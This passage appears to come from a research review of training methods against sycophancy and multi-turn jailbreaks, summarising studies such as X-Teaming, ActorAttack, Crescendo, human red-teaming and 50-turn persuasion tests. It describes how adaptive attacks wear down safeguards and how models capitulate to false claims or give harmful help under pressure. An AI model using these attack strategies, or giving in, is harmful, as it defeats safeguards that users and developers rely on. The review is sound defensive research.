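In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reward honesty without an answer key by borrowing the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method for surveys whose answers nobody can check. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method gives a higher score to answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so when they report it sincerely, the group's average prediction is usually too low.

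In training, the respondents are 64 replies that the model writes to the same prompt, in which a user has already pushed an opinion. Reply $i$ receives

$$r_i = \log\frac{\bar{x}_{a_i}}{\bar{y}_{a_i}} + \sum_k \bar{x}_k \log\frac{y_{i,k}}{\bar{x}_k}$$

where $a_i$ is its answer, $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of the group that gave answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ is the group's average prediction of that share (a geometric mean), and $y_{i,k}$ is the reply's own prediction. The second term rewards accurate predictions. Suppose the user insists that a false statement is true, and 60 percent of the replies say "false" although every reply predicted 45 percent. Then "false" earns $\log(0.60/0.45) = 0.29$ from the first term, and "true" earns $\log(0.40/0.55) = -0.32$. The second term takes 0.05 from both. GRPO therefore makes "false" more likely, even though nobody told the trainer which answer was right.

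This rewards the model for reporting what it already believes, which may be wrong. The proofs assume that each reply comes from a rational respondent with private beliefs. They show that, in a large enough group, following the user earns less reward on average than answering honestly, but not that training converges on honest answers.

After training with the truth serum, SmolLM3-3B changed its answer under pressure 4 percent of the time on 100 test questions, down from 23 percent, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 percent. Ordinary fine-tuning on labelled examples cut the changes to 1 percent with about one eightieth of the computation, so the truth serum makes sense mainly when a trainer has no labels.

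For longer arguments, the team adapted SYCON-Bench, a collection of five-turn dialogues in which the user keeps pushing back. They turned each dialogue into five training examples, one ending at each user message, which amounts to using final-turn reward at every possible stopping point. The model had to choose between two answers in every reply. Its earlier replies were synthetic and always gave the same answer, because a history in which it changed its mind would have demonstrated the behaviour that training was meant to remove.

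After training, SmolLM3-3B held its position for an average of 0.79 more turns out of five, Phi-3-mini for 1.04 more, and Gemma-3-4B for 0.62 more. The gains for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B were too small to rule out chance. But two of the three kinds of dialogue measure little more than whether the model sticks to one answer. In the debates, a reply counts as good if it matches the model's first answer, and in the dialogues about stereotypes the right answer is always "false". The correct option varies only in the dialogues built on a false premise.

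A model can change its answers less often because it gives the same answer to every question, as happened in two runs on the true-or-false questions. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions, the model settled on one answer to everything. Under the prompt used in training, its rate of changing answers fell by 24 points, but its accuracy under pressure fell by 25. Phi-3-mini collapsed in the same way late in its run, so the researchers used an earlier version of the model. They chose that version by checking it against the correct answers, which the method was not supposed to need.

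It is also unclear what caused the gains. Rewarding only the predictions reduced answer changes almost as much as the full reward did, even though the prediction reward doesn't depend on the answer.

### Scoring pressure and evidence separately

A reward based only on whether the answer changed is the same whether the manager merely insists or produces a contract. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) varies pressure and evidence independently. In the letter example, this design would give the model a personnel record showing two years and seven months in some prompts and three years in others, while the manager insists on three years every time. The model should follow the record in both cases.

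Their 800 training groups cover mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion. Each group has a question, two opposing pieces of evidence and a user who asserts the same opinion with three degrees of authority, from student to Nobel laureate. The model first answers without any pressure, once for each piece of evidence. These answers serve as reference points. A classifier then estimates the probability $e$ that a new reply agrees with the reference answer for the same evidence, and the probability $c$ that it contradicts it. The reward has five parts:

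- resistance to pressure, $1 - c$;
- fidelity to the evidence, $e$;
- a further $e - c$ when the evidence goes against the user;
- a penalty for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion;
- in mathematics and physics, extra weight on $e$ as a stand-in for correctness.

Without the first part, Llama-3.1-8B's replies shifted about five times as much between weak and strong pressure. Without the penalty, hedging and agreement returned. The parts therefore seem to do different jobs. However, the penalty also applies when the evidence supports the user, and then it pushes the model away from the right answer.

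Gains on the team's own test were small, partly because the models already did well. Averaged over seven models, the share of replies that kept the position the model took without pressure rose from 96.1 to 97.2 percent on factual questions and from 94.2 to 96.6 percent on opinion questions. The gain was larger on a test in which the user suggested a wrong answer in the question itself, where the rate of going along with the suggestion fell by about 16 points on each of five models.

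Training also failed in places. An early version learned to write short, noncommittal replies, which all earned similar rewards and so gave GRPO no useful signal. Adding a round of supervised fine-tuning first fixed this, but it made Llama-3.1-8B far more sensitive to pressure on factual questions, and the reinforcement learning afterwards only returned it to its starting level. (The trained model's printed scores for factual and opinion questions are identical on all four measures, so one set is probably a misprint.) Resistance to emotional pressure on opinion questions didn't improve.

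### Histories, persuaders and rewards

| Study | Earlier replies in the training data | Persuader | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stengel-Eskin and colleagues | Written by two small models as they argue | Adaptive | Right answers, now and later |
| Tan and colleagues | Simulated dialogues with ideal replies | Prewritten | Right answers |
| Huang and colleagues | The model's own failures | Prewritten | A right first answer |
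| Mytsyk and colleagues | Synthetic, with one constant answer | Prewritten | Answers more common than predicted |
| Mohsin and colleagues | None, since each prompt is one message | Prewritten | The unpressured answer to the same evidence |

Only the oldest of these methods trains on arguments in which the persuader responds to what the other side said. None of the five studies trains the persuader alongside the model, although this approach works for harmful requests and could presumably be used here.

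The constant history in the truth-serum study also gives the model no practice at recovering from a concession. The conversations in all five studies last at most five turns, whereas *SPINE* (2026) tests models under adaptive pressure for up to 25.

### Moral arguments have no answer key

Almost all of this training uses questions with a known answer. Suppose instead the manager argues that the employee has had a terrible year, that the missing five months hurt nobody, and that a decent person would round up. The manager hasn't offered any new fact, but the argument might still contain a consideration that the model had overlooked. Whether it should change the model's mind is a moral question. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) tests persuasion on moral problems with one persuader that may use only information and another that connects its view to values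 the listener already holds.

Trainers have mostly used the model's own earlier position in place of an answer key. Mohsin and colleagues reward closeness to the unpressured answer on opinion questions, and the truth-serum study counts agreement with the first reply in its debates. Both methods can reduce capitulation to mere insistence, but neither provides a way to recognise a good moral argument. The gains also didn't carry over to moral questions. On ELEPHANT, a test built from everyday requests for advice, the separated reward didn't make models less likely to side with the person telling the story or more likely to question a user's assumptions.

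Another substitute is the quality of the argument. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to check that nobody could satisfy both duties in any of them. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical standpoint, such as utilitarianism, then compared them in pairs. Arguments that won more comparisons earned more reward.

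The model became more decisive. On ambiguous moral questions, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3. But it sided with the narrator on ELEPHANT nearly as often as before (44.0 percent, down from 45.3), accepted the user's framing more often (7.5 percent, up from 5.2) and became slightly worse at identifying the morals of fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts adopts the user's premise because it is the easiest one to use. The tests used single exchanges, and the team trained each version only once. Still, a manager who describes rounding up as a kindness might get a firmer endorsement from this model than from the original.

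When both sides of a conflict are legitimate, some researchers steer models without training them. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) used system prompts or changes to the models' activations to steer three models toward one of two opposed values, such as personal freedom and security. A simulated user then argued for the same value or its opposite over ten turns. When the user argued for the opposite value, the side that matched the model's original leaning usually won, and steering that seemed to work early on often faded or reversed. Changing the activations had a more lasting effect than system prompts, but in one direction it made the replies incoherent.

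A trainer could extend the design that separates pressure from evidence to moral disputes. The user would press equally hard in every version of a conversation, but only some versions would contain a relevant new consideration, such as the employee's unpaid leave explaining the gap in the dates. People would have to judge which considerations ought to matter, and they would sometimes disagree. In those cases, the trainer would at least know not to reward the model for either holding firm or giving way.

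## Does the resistance hold against attackers the model was not trained on?

A model that leaves the false award out of the letter learned to do so from particular managers with particular aims. It may do worse when the same kind of manager wants something else, such as a false degree on a CV. It may also give in to an automated attacker that uses methods missing from its training data, or to a real person who changes approach halfway through. A model can resist in one of these cases and fail in the others, though researchers often call all of them generalisation.

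The resistance holds best when only the attacker's goals are new. *ShallowDefend* used the same five families of scripted attack in training and testing, but tested on goals held back from its training list and on others from HarmBench. Training with the rule-based reward raised the share of conversations in which Llama replied safely from 54.5 to 98.8 percent for the held-back goals and from 62.5 to 99.5 percent for the HarmBench goals. So the model's resistance extended beyond the specific requests it was trained on, at least for attacks that follow a familiar script.

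### Resistance to ActorAttack but not to X-Teaming

The clearest failure is against X-Teaming, a new automated attacker. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on SafeMTData, whose conversations come from ActorAttack. ActorAttack succeeded against the trained model 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 79.0 percent against the ordinary model, so a developer who tested only with ActorAttack would have thought the trained model fairly safe. But X-Teaming succeeded against the trained model on 91.8 percent of goals, slightly more than its 85.5 percent against the ordinary one.

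The benefit seemed to carry over to Crescendo, which succeeded 60.0 percent of the time against the ordinary model and 12.0 percent against the trained one. Rahman and colleagues describe Crescendo's code as closed, so these figures may come from a different test set-up. The apparent carry-over fits Husieva and Alvarez's finding that harm looks similar inside a model under Crescendo and ActorAttack but not under X-Teaming.

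X-Teaming had one unfair advantage, because Rahman and colleagues chose its settings by testing them on this same trained model. That may be why it did slightly better here than against the ordinary Llama, but it can't explain much of a 70-point gap. In those tests, X-Teaming succeeded 70.7 percent of the time even with only ten plans per goal and no rewording of failed messages. Allowing one rewording raised this to 92.7 percent, and allowing 40 plans without rewording raised it to 97.6 percent. The tests seem to have used only 41 goals, so differences of a few points mean little.

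### What XGuard-Train added

Rahman and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on general instruction data, either alone or mixed with one of the two safety sets. For XGuard-Train they used 14,000 of its conversations. The table gives attack success rates in percent, and an asterisk marks a larger attack budget:

| Model and training data | X-Teaming, as given in the text | X-Teaming, as given in the results table | ActorAttack |
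|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, general data only | 80.5 | 80.5 | 44.0 |
| Llama with SafeMTData | 49.1 | 93.7* | 8.9 |
| Llama with XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 52.2* | 18.9 |
| Qwen, general data only | – | 79.2 | 21.4 |
| Qwen with SafeMTData | – | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| Qwen with XGuard-Train | – | 40.9 | 18.2 |

The two sets of Llama figures differ because the attacker had a larger budget in one of them, with 50 plans per goal, up to ten turns, and five attempts at rewording a message. The lower figures are not marked as using this budget, so they presumably come from the ordinary settings of ten plans, seven turns and four rewordings. Attacks on the model trained on XGuard-Train succeeded for fewer than a quarter of goals with the smaller budget and more than half with the larger one.

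The 80.5 percent for general data has no asterisk, so it can be compared with 49.1 and 22.6. The attacker had more attempts in the 93.7 percent result, so comparing 80.5 with that figure would wrongly suggest that SafeMTData made Llama easier to attack. The paper's headline improvement of 28.3 percent over SafeMTData also depends on the smaller budget. It is the relative fall in the average success rate of the two attacks, from 29.0 to 20.8 percent.

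The Qwen figures are easier to interpret because none has an asterisk. Each dataset mostly protected Qwen against the attacker that had produced it. SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than half but left X-Teaming's almost unchanged. XGuard-Train nearly halved X-Teaming's success rate but lowered ActorAttack's by only three points. On Llama, however, XGuard-Train also cut ActorAttack's success rate by more than half, so its protection did extend to a new attacker there. Neither dataset helped much against single-message attacks. On WildGuard's disguised harmful requests, XGuard-Train lowered Llama's failure rate from 25.8 to 23.7 percent and raised Qwen's from 27.3 to 28.8 percent.

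### MTSA against outside attacks

The results from *MTSA* look more encouraging. *MTSA* tested Zephyr-7B against ActorAttack and against RedQueen, in which the user claims to be trying to prevent harm. After three rounds of training, ActorAttack's success rate had fallen by 71 percent, from 43.5 to 12.5 percent, and RedQueen's by 66 percent, from 57.5 to 19.5 percent. The reduction against the method's own final attacker was 68 percent, so the model resisted the outside attacks about as well as the one it had trained with.

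The paper calls ActorAttack and RedQueen out-of-domain, which slightly overstates how different they are from the attacks used in training. The researchers designed their attacker by sorting existing multi-turn methods into four strategies, and the work they reviewed included both. Both were also weaker than the trained attacker to begin with. The experiment didn't include an attacker stronger than the one used in training, such as X-Teaming, which is the kind of attacker SafeMTData failed against.

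### Professional red-teamers in 2024

The best-known test with people predates most of this training. In 2024, Li and colleagues had their professional red-teamers attack defended versions of Llama-3-8B, with 240 HarmBench goals for each. The study's 537 published conversations are successful attacks. For three of the defences, the researchers also ran six automated attacks and counted a goal as reached if any of the six worked. The table gives the percentage of goals reached:

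| Defence | People | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 51.7 | 8.3 |
| Latent adversarial training | 75.4 | 10.0 |
| DERTA, which trains refusals to begin partway through a reply | 87.9 | 68.3 |

People also got past a fourth defence, the commercial system CYGNET, on 70.4 percent of goals. Its developers had reported that standard automated attacks had a success rate of zero. CYGNET therefore looked safer than circuit breakers in automated tests but was easier for people to defeat, although the comparison is rough because the set-ups differed.

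Much of the human advantage over automated attacks in 2024 probably came from having several turns. All six automated attacks used a single message, whereas 91.6 percent of the successful human attacks on the same goals took more than one turn. The gap therefore doesn't show that people are much better than machines at persuasion, and Li and colleagues warn against a one-to-one comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran automated multi-turn Crescendo attacks on the model with circuit breakers, and 54.2 percent succeeded, close to the 51.7 percent of goals that people reached. The first figure counts attempts and the second counts goals, so the match may be partly luck.

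The red-teamers' notes show them adapting. One had relied on a trick against CYGNET, found it nearly useless against latent adversarial training, and then found a different trick that worked.

### Replaying old conversations

The published conversations were still a hard test in October 2026, when *ShallowDefend* compared defences on five sources of attacks. Every method on Llama-3.1-8B, and all but one on Qwen3-8B, had its lowest safe rate on these conversations. The original Llama model replied safely to them 38.0 percent of the time, compared with 58.5 percent after training with the rule-based reward and 71.1 percent with the judge-based one. Training helped, but far less than one would expect from the other four sources, on each of which both trained variants scored at least 96.6 percent.

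This test is static because testers replay only the red-teamers' old messages. Suppose the manager in one recording got the original model to put the award in the letter on the fourth turn. If a new model refuses at that point, there are no more messages to replay, so the testers count the conversation as safe, even though a real manager could try something else.

Attackers who can keep trying can succeed far more often than tests on recorded conversations suggest. Suppose a model gives way in 10 of 100 recorded conversations. If the attackers in the other 90 could each try twice more, with a 30 percent chance of success each time, about 46 of them would succeed, raising the attack success rate from 10 percent to 56 percent. Live attackers can also use the model's refusals to work out what might succeed next, which isn't possible in a recording.

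Replaying successful attacks also has an opposite bias, because the collection includes only conversations that had already worked on some model and leaves out the red-teamers' failures. A safe rate of 58.5 percent is useful for comparing models on the same difficult messages, but it doesn't mean a person would succeed 41.5 percent of the time. Nor does it measure how long a model would resist someone who reads its replies.

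### Variety in the training attacks

The contrast between SafeMTData and XGuard-Train suggests that training on more varied attacks produces resistance that generalizes better. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) later retested XGuard-Train in *Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*, running seven multi-turn attacks on several defended versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks succeeded 74.9 percent of the time on average against the undefended model and 44.4 percent against the one trained on XGuard-Train. X-Teaming still reached 58.3 percent of its goals against the XGuard-Train model. That is much closer to the 52.2 percent that Rahman and colleagues got with the larger budget than to their 22.6 percent.

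Training on XGuard-Train cut Crescendo's success rate by 62 percent, from 74.2 to 28.3 percent, but cut X-Teaming's by only 36 percent, even though X-Teaming had supplied the training data. The success rate of Chain of Attack, which was new to the model, fell by just 19 percent, from 98.3 to 79.2 percent. Familiarity with an attack and the attack's strength both matter, and a strong attack can remain dangerous even to a model that has trained on it.

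Miah and colleagues also trained their own defence on conversations from five of the seven attacks. Before each reply, the model lists signs of manipulation, compares an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. The attacks' average success rate fell from 79.0 to 12.5 percent on the five used in training and from 64.6 to 19.6 percent on the two left out, so most of the benefit carried over. However, one of those two was an automated foot-in-the-door attack, which relies on gradual escalation, and the training had already taught the model to look for that sign.

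In their tests, an attack called ICON placed a harmful request inside an authoritative-looking frame. It succeeded 86.7 percent of the time against the undefended model, 65.0 percent after training on XGuard-Train, and only 1.7 percent after training that included ICON conversations. Training can apparently block a known attack almost completely, but this is little evidence that the model would resist a new one.

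However, variety doesn't fully explain resistance to new attacks. The seven attacks had an average success rate of 37.5 percent against a model trained on RedQueen conversations, which all use a similar pretext. That was lower than the rate against the model trained on XGuard-Train, even though RedQueen was not among the seven. The RedQueen model learned by preference optimisation rather than supervised fine-tuning, so the method may have helped. It also fully answered only 71.1 percent of harmless requests on a test of over-refusal, compared with 83.3 percent for the XGuard-Train model, so some of its apparent resistance may just be a greater tendency to refuse. Miah and colleagues' own model answered 93.0 percent, almost the same as the undefended model, so over-refusal can't explain its results. None of these studies varied the number of attack types while keeping the amount of data and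 the training method fixed.

### The attacker's budget and the judge

Test results also depend on choices unrelated to the defending model. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, ActorAttack succeeded 79.0 percent of the time against ordinary Llama-3-8B on HarmBench. Yan and colleagues report 14.0 percent for the same attack, model and benchmark. A trained model with a 21.4 percent attack success rate in Rahman and colleagues' tests would therefore look less resistant than the ordinary model in Yan and colleagues' tests.

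Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, measured this problem by rebuilding five attacks in a common framework. They first gave each attack its original settings, with up to 50 exchanges with the target. Then they limited every attack to ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no fresh starts. Finally, they counted a success only if three different judges agreed. The success rates on Llama-3-8B, in percent, were as follows:

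| Attack | Original settings and judge | Limited budget, original judge | Limited budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot-in-the-door | 93.1 | 88.7 | 22.6 |
| Chain of Attack | 83.7 | 62.9 | 34.6 |
| X-Teaming | 76.6 | 45.3 | 39.0 |
| Crescendo | 61.0 | 57.9 | 45.9 |
| ActorAttack | 52.2 | 25.2 | 18.9 |

Foot-in-the-door ranked first under its own permissive judge but ended up fourth, while Crescendo rose from fourth to first. X-Teaming lost 31 points when it could no longer restart with a new plan, but Crescendo barely changed. The framework tested no models with special multi-turn training, but the choice of budget and judge could also make a defence look good or bad, so a developer comparing two defences needs to keep both the same.

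A usable report therefore needs more than a success rate. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend stating the maximum number of turns, whether the attacker can see hidden signals from the model's safeguards, whether each trial starts a fresh conversation, and whether one harmful reply counts as success.

### Attackers that read the replies

Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest attacks under the controlled conditions, write each message after reading the target's last reply. The other three plan their messages in advance. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with those from other attacks, its success rate fell substantially. This supports the idea that adapting to the target's replies makes an attacker stronger, although the components also differ in other ways.

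Combining Crescendo's message writing with X-Teaming's methods for rewording and retrying produced an attack that outperformed both on 19 of 21 models. An attacker can therefore build a new attack from published methods, and a model trained against each source separately may not resist the combination. Trained attackers are also improving. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) reads each reply and chooses when to stop. Its first attempts succeeded 59.6 percent of the time on average against four safety-hardened models, including GPT-6 Astra.

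People may find weaknesses that automated attackers miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that, on a selected set of defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time, while a group of people collectively succeeded every time. Published tests of the models trained on XGuard-Train, and of those in *MTSA* and *ShallowDefend*, have used automated attackers or recordings of people, but not people who could read the models' replies and try again.

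## Does the resistance last deep into a long conversation?

Most of the training conversations described so far are much shorter than the ones people can have with a deployed model. Those in XGuard-Train and SafeMTData average about five turns, and the attacker in *MTSA* trained with a limit of five. Rahman and colleagues found that X-Teaming's successful attacks averaged between 1,647 and 5,330 tokens, depending on the target. At that time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could take in 200,000 tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash a million. Training on such short conversations gives a model almost no practice at leaving out the false award on the fortieth turn, even if it has learned to do so on the fourth.

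### Many turns and many tokens

A manager who sends 100 short messages and gets 100 short replies has used perhaps 20,000 tokens and had 100 chances to persuade the model. A manager who pastes in a 300-page staff handbook and then asks for the award, all in a single turn, has had only one chance but has used well over 100,000 tokens, which gives the model much more text to keep track of.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests only the effect of extra text, none of it meant to persuade. The researchers padded harmless and harmful tasks for AI agents with 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of random characters, related text or unrelated text. Padding of the same length made some models refuse more often and others less often. Models built to read one or two million tokens also lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmful and harmless tasks, so a model that completes fewer harmful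 tasks at that length may be failing at them rather than refusing. These results are a reason to test refusals at every length a product allows, but they can't replace a test of persistent persuasion.

### How a small risk adds up

Statisticians who study how long machines or patients last use two quantities that carry over to conversations, and *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies them to models that give up correct answers. The hazard $h_t$ is the chance that a model fails on turn $t$, given that it has not failed before. Survival $S(t)$ is the chance that it gets through the first $t$ turns without failing:

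$$S(t) = \prod_{s=1}^{t} (1 - h_s)$$

If the model has a 2 percent chance of giving in on each turn, it holds out for 25 turns with probability $0.98^{25}$, or 60 percent, and for 100 turns with probability 13 percent. For it to hold out for 100 turns nine times out of ten, the chance of giving in on each turn would have to be about 0.1 percent.

Real hazards need not be constant. Each concession may make the next one easier. Suppose the manager wins a small concession every five turns, and each one adds two points to the hazard, so that it is 2 percent on the first five turns, 4 percent on the next five, and so on. Or the early turns may be the dangerous ones. Suppose the hazard is 10 percent for five turns and 0.5 percent after that. The table gives the percentage of conversations that survive:

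| Hazard | 5 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 2 percent | 90 | 60 | 36 |
| Rising with each concession | 90 | 21 | 0.3 |
| High at first, then settling | 59 | 53 | 47 |

A five-turn test can't distinguish the first two models, and it ranks the third last, although the third is the safest by turn 50. A developer has to run long conversations to choose between these models.

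A falling hazard doesn't prove that the model gets firmer, either. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of giving way on each turn for half of all requests and never gives way on the other half. Its overall hazard falls from 10 percent on the first turn to about 2 percent on the eleventh, even though the model hasn't changed, because by then it has already given way on most of the requests it was weak on.

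Some reports of growing harm partly reflect how harm is counted. In *SAGE*, Jindal, Shrawgi and colleagues (2025) had simulated users, each with one of 32 personalities, talk to seven models for up to five to seven turns. They concluded that harm rises steadily with the length of the conversation. But their main measure counts a conversation as harmful if any reply in it is harmful, so the share of harmful conversations rises with length even when the risk on each turn stays the same.

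### Fifty turns of persistence

The longest of these tests avoids that problem by scoring each reply separately and continuing after the first failure. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three ordinary open models: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing one harmful goal, concerning either weapons or specialised medical advice such as dosages. The researchers ran 2,500 long conversations for each pairing of model and goal, and Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply.

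They describe the conversations as 101 turns deep, but they count each message as a turn. In the terms used here, their conversations last 51 turns, and their shorter ones last six. The safe rates, in percent, were as follows:

| Model and goal | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
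| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

On average, the safe rate fell by 47 points over the five turns after the opening one and by another 19 over the next 45. Most of the drop came within the range of turns that current training data covers, but the rate kept falling beyond it. Because a model can give a safe reply after an unsafe one, the safe rate at a given turn can be higher than the share of conversations that have stayed safe up to that point. At most 15 percent of Gemma's medical conversations stayed safe throughout, and the true share could be much lower.

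Salmani and Lewis also labelled the user's messages. These became less harmful as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which suggests that something earlier in the conversation was causing the decline. But a mild follow-up can still serve a harmful goal, as they acknowledge, and a judge may be more likely to label a reply unsafe after reading forty turns about weapons. They tested only two goals with a single judge. The experiment is good evidence that a model can be safe on the first turn and unsafe by the fiftieth, but weak evidence of how large the decline would be for other requests.

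### Twenty-five turns with a mistaken user

*SPINE* tests sycophancy rather than harmful help. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a user who sincerely believes something false and must make a new argument every turn, choosing from 24 tactics. A conversation ends when the model being tested asserts the false claim in its own voice (a "collapse") or after 25 turns. On 100 questions with a false premise, four commercial models with no special training against long pressure collapsed between 65 and 97 percent of the time.

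The published totals make it possible to work out the hazard over each block of five turns. The table shows what percentage of the conversations still standing at the start of a block collapsed during it:

| Model | Turns 1–5 | 6–10 | 11–15 | 16–20 | 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 27 | 15 | 11 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 34 | 21 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 52 | 38 | 33 | 20 |
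| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 86 | 43 | 25 | 0 |

(The first column includes between two and eight questions per model on which it never gave the right answer. Gemini had only seven conversations left after turn 10, so its last three figures mean little.)

The hazard is highest in the first ten turns and then mostly falls, as one would expect if each model is firm on some questions and shaky on others. For GPT-5.6 Terra it was still 17 percent in the last block, though that is only seven of 42 conversations.

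On 100 requests for advice that rested on a stereotype, GPT-5.6 Terra never collapsed in the first five turns. By turn 25 it had collapsed on 20 of them, so a five-turn test would have shown no failures.

The quality of the persuader mattered more as the conversations got longer. When the researchers replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with the weaker Haiku 4.5 as the persuader, DeepSeek's collapse rate fell only from 50 to 46 percent at turn 5, but from 92 to 75 percent at turn 25. A weak simulated user may therefore be good enough for short training conversations but too easy to resist in long ones.

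Forgetting doesn't explain most of these failures. The researchers could read the private reasoning of four models, and it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they examined, depending on the model and the kind of question. Conversation length can't be the whole explanation either. The open model Olmo-3-7B-Instruct saw only its ten most recent turns, so its input stopped growing after the tenth turn, yet about a third of its remaining conversations collapsed in each of the next two blocks.

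### Repeating an argument and adapting it

*Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, separates the effect of persistent disagreement from that of adaptive persuasion. Nine ordinary models gave verdicts on borderline material, such as whether a comment was toxic, and then faced ten turns of disagreement. When the user repeated a scripted expression of doubt, a counterargument or an appeal to expert authority, models kept about 80 percent of their verdicts, and the figure hardly changed after the second turn. A false claim that three other reviewers all disagreed changed more verdicts at first, but its effect levelled off around turn 4. An adaptive persuader, which wrote each message after reading the conversation so far, was no more effective than most of the scripts at first, but by turn 10 models kept only about half of their verdicts.

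Ten turns of the same insistence may test a model no harder than two turns. If a developer lengthens the training conversations by having the manager say "but it was three years" thirty times, the model will probably learn little from the last 28 repetitions.

The answer format also matters. Against the adaptive persuader, yes-or-no verdicts had changed in 30.5 percent of cases after one turn and 54.5 percent after ten. On a five-point scale, verdicts had changed in 10.2 percent of cases after one turn and 44.5 percent after ten. A graded verdict can shift gradually, so tests that score only clear reversals may miss the early changes.

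### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models don't drift further and further from their instructions but settle at a steady distance. They define drift on turn $t$ as the divergence $D_t$ between a model's predictions for its next words and those of GPT-4.1, which serves as the reference. They then fit a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

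$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b D_t$$

If $b$ is negative, drift tends to shrink when it is above $-a/b$ and grow when it is below that balance point. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user asked for changes that broke them. In that test, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so the balance point was 20.4.

The researchers also tested reminders in simulated shopping and airline conversations. Three open models played customers with a set goal, which the researchers restated at turns 4 and 7. Average divergence fell by 6 to 12 percent, and a judge's rating of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. In some runs, however, the drift resumed after the reminder. With reminders, the balance point in the rewriting task fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama-3.1-70B.

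The evidence for a pull back toward the balance point is weaker than it looks. Moving $D_t$ to the right-hand side gives $D_{t+1} = a + (1+b)D_t$. Several of the fitted values of $b$ are close to −1, which makes the last term almost zero, so the drift on one turn barely predicts the drift on the next. Random scatter around a fixed average would give the same slope. For Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, $b$ was −2.44, which makes the multiplier −1.44. Taken literally, this means the drift would swing back and forth by a larger amount each turn. The rewriting conversations had only eight turns, too few to fit such a line reliably. The safer conclusion is that drift didn't grow steadily over a short conversation, and that reminding the model of its goal usually helped.

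These experiments also did not involve harmful requests. If the same pattern did hold for safety, it would be only mildly reassuring, because a model whose behaviour has levelled off can still have a constant risk of failure on each turn. At a risk of 2 percent per turn, only 13 percent of conversations would reach 100 turns without a failure. Levelling off is therefore much more useful for a customer-service bot that can recover from a clumsy reply than for a model that must never give one particular answer.

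### Models that have had multi-turn training

Salmani and Lewis, *SPINE*, *Jagged Judges*, Jindal and colleagues, and Dongre and colleagues all tested ordinary models. Only a few studies of models given multi-turn adversarial training have varied or tracked the number of turns, and they stop at ten.

Rahman and colleagues varied X-Teaming's turn limit against Llama-3-8B trained on SafeMTData. The attack succeeded on 19.5 percent of goals with two turns, 92.7 percent with eight and 87.8 percent with ten. They suggest that the rate fell because very long conversations may dilute the context for both sides. But with only about 41 goals, the drop amounts to two successes, which could easily be chance. With a limit of seven turns and otherwise the same settings, the attack succeeded on 70.7 percent of goals, nine fewer goals than with eight turns. Such a large difference from one extra turn suggests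 that the results vary a good deal from run to run.

With only two turns, X-Teaming has to skip most of its planned path, so the steep rise from two turns to eight doesn't show that the model's resistance weakened as the conversation went on.

The attacker in *MTSA* was most effective on the third turn and weakened through the eighth, and its messages became less varied. The researchers attribute this to the attacker's training, in which it had learned to succeed within the first few turns but not to plan further ahead. If so, a defender may look safe on turn 8 only because the attacks have become weaker. The defender trained with *MTSA* gave less harmful replies than its rivals on every turn compared, but this result covers only short conversations.

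*SaFeR-Steer* comes closest to a direct test. Its training conversations have up to ten turns, with an average of 6.2 for fine-tuning and 7.3 for reinforcement learning. Training raised the multi-turn safety score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 24.7 to 64.9, and the survival curves show failures moving to later turns. This is an improvement because many users stop before reaching those turns. But the model still fails, and the test conversations have the same range of lengths as the training ones, so it is unknown whether the gain would persist at turn 30.

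### How much of the conversation matters

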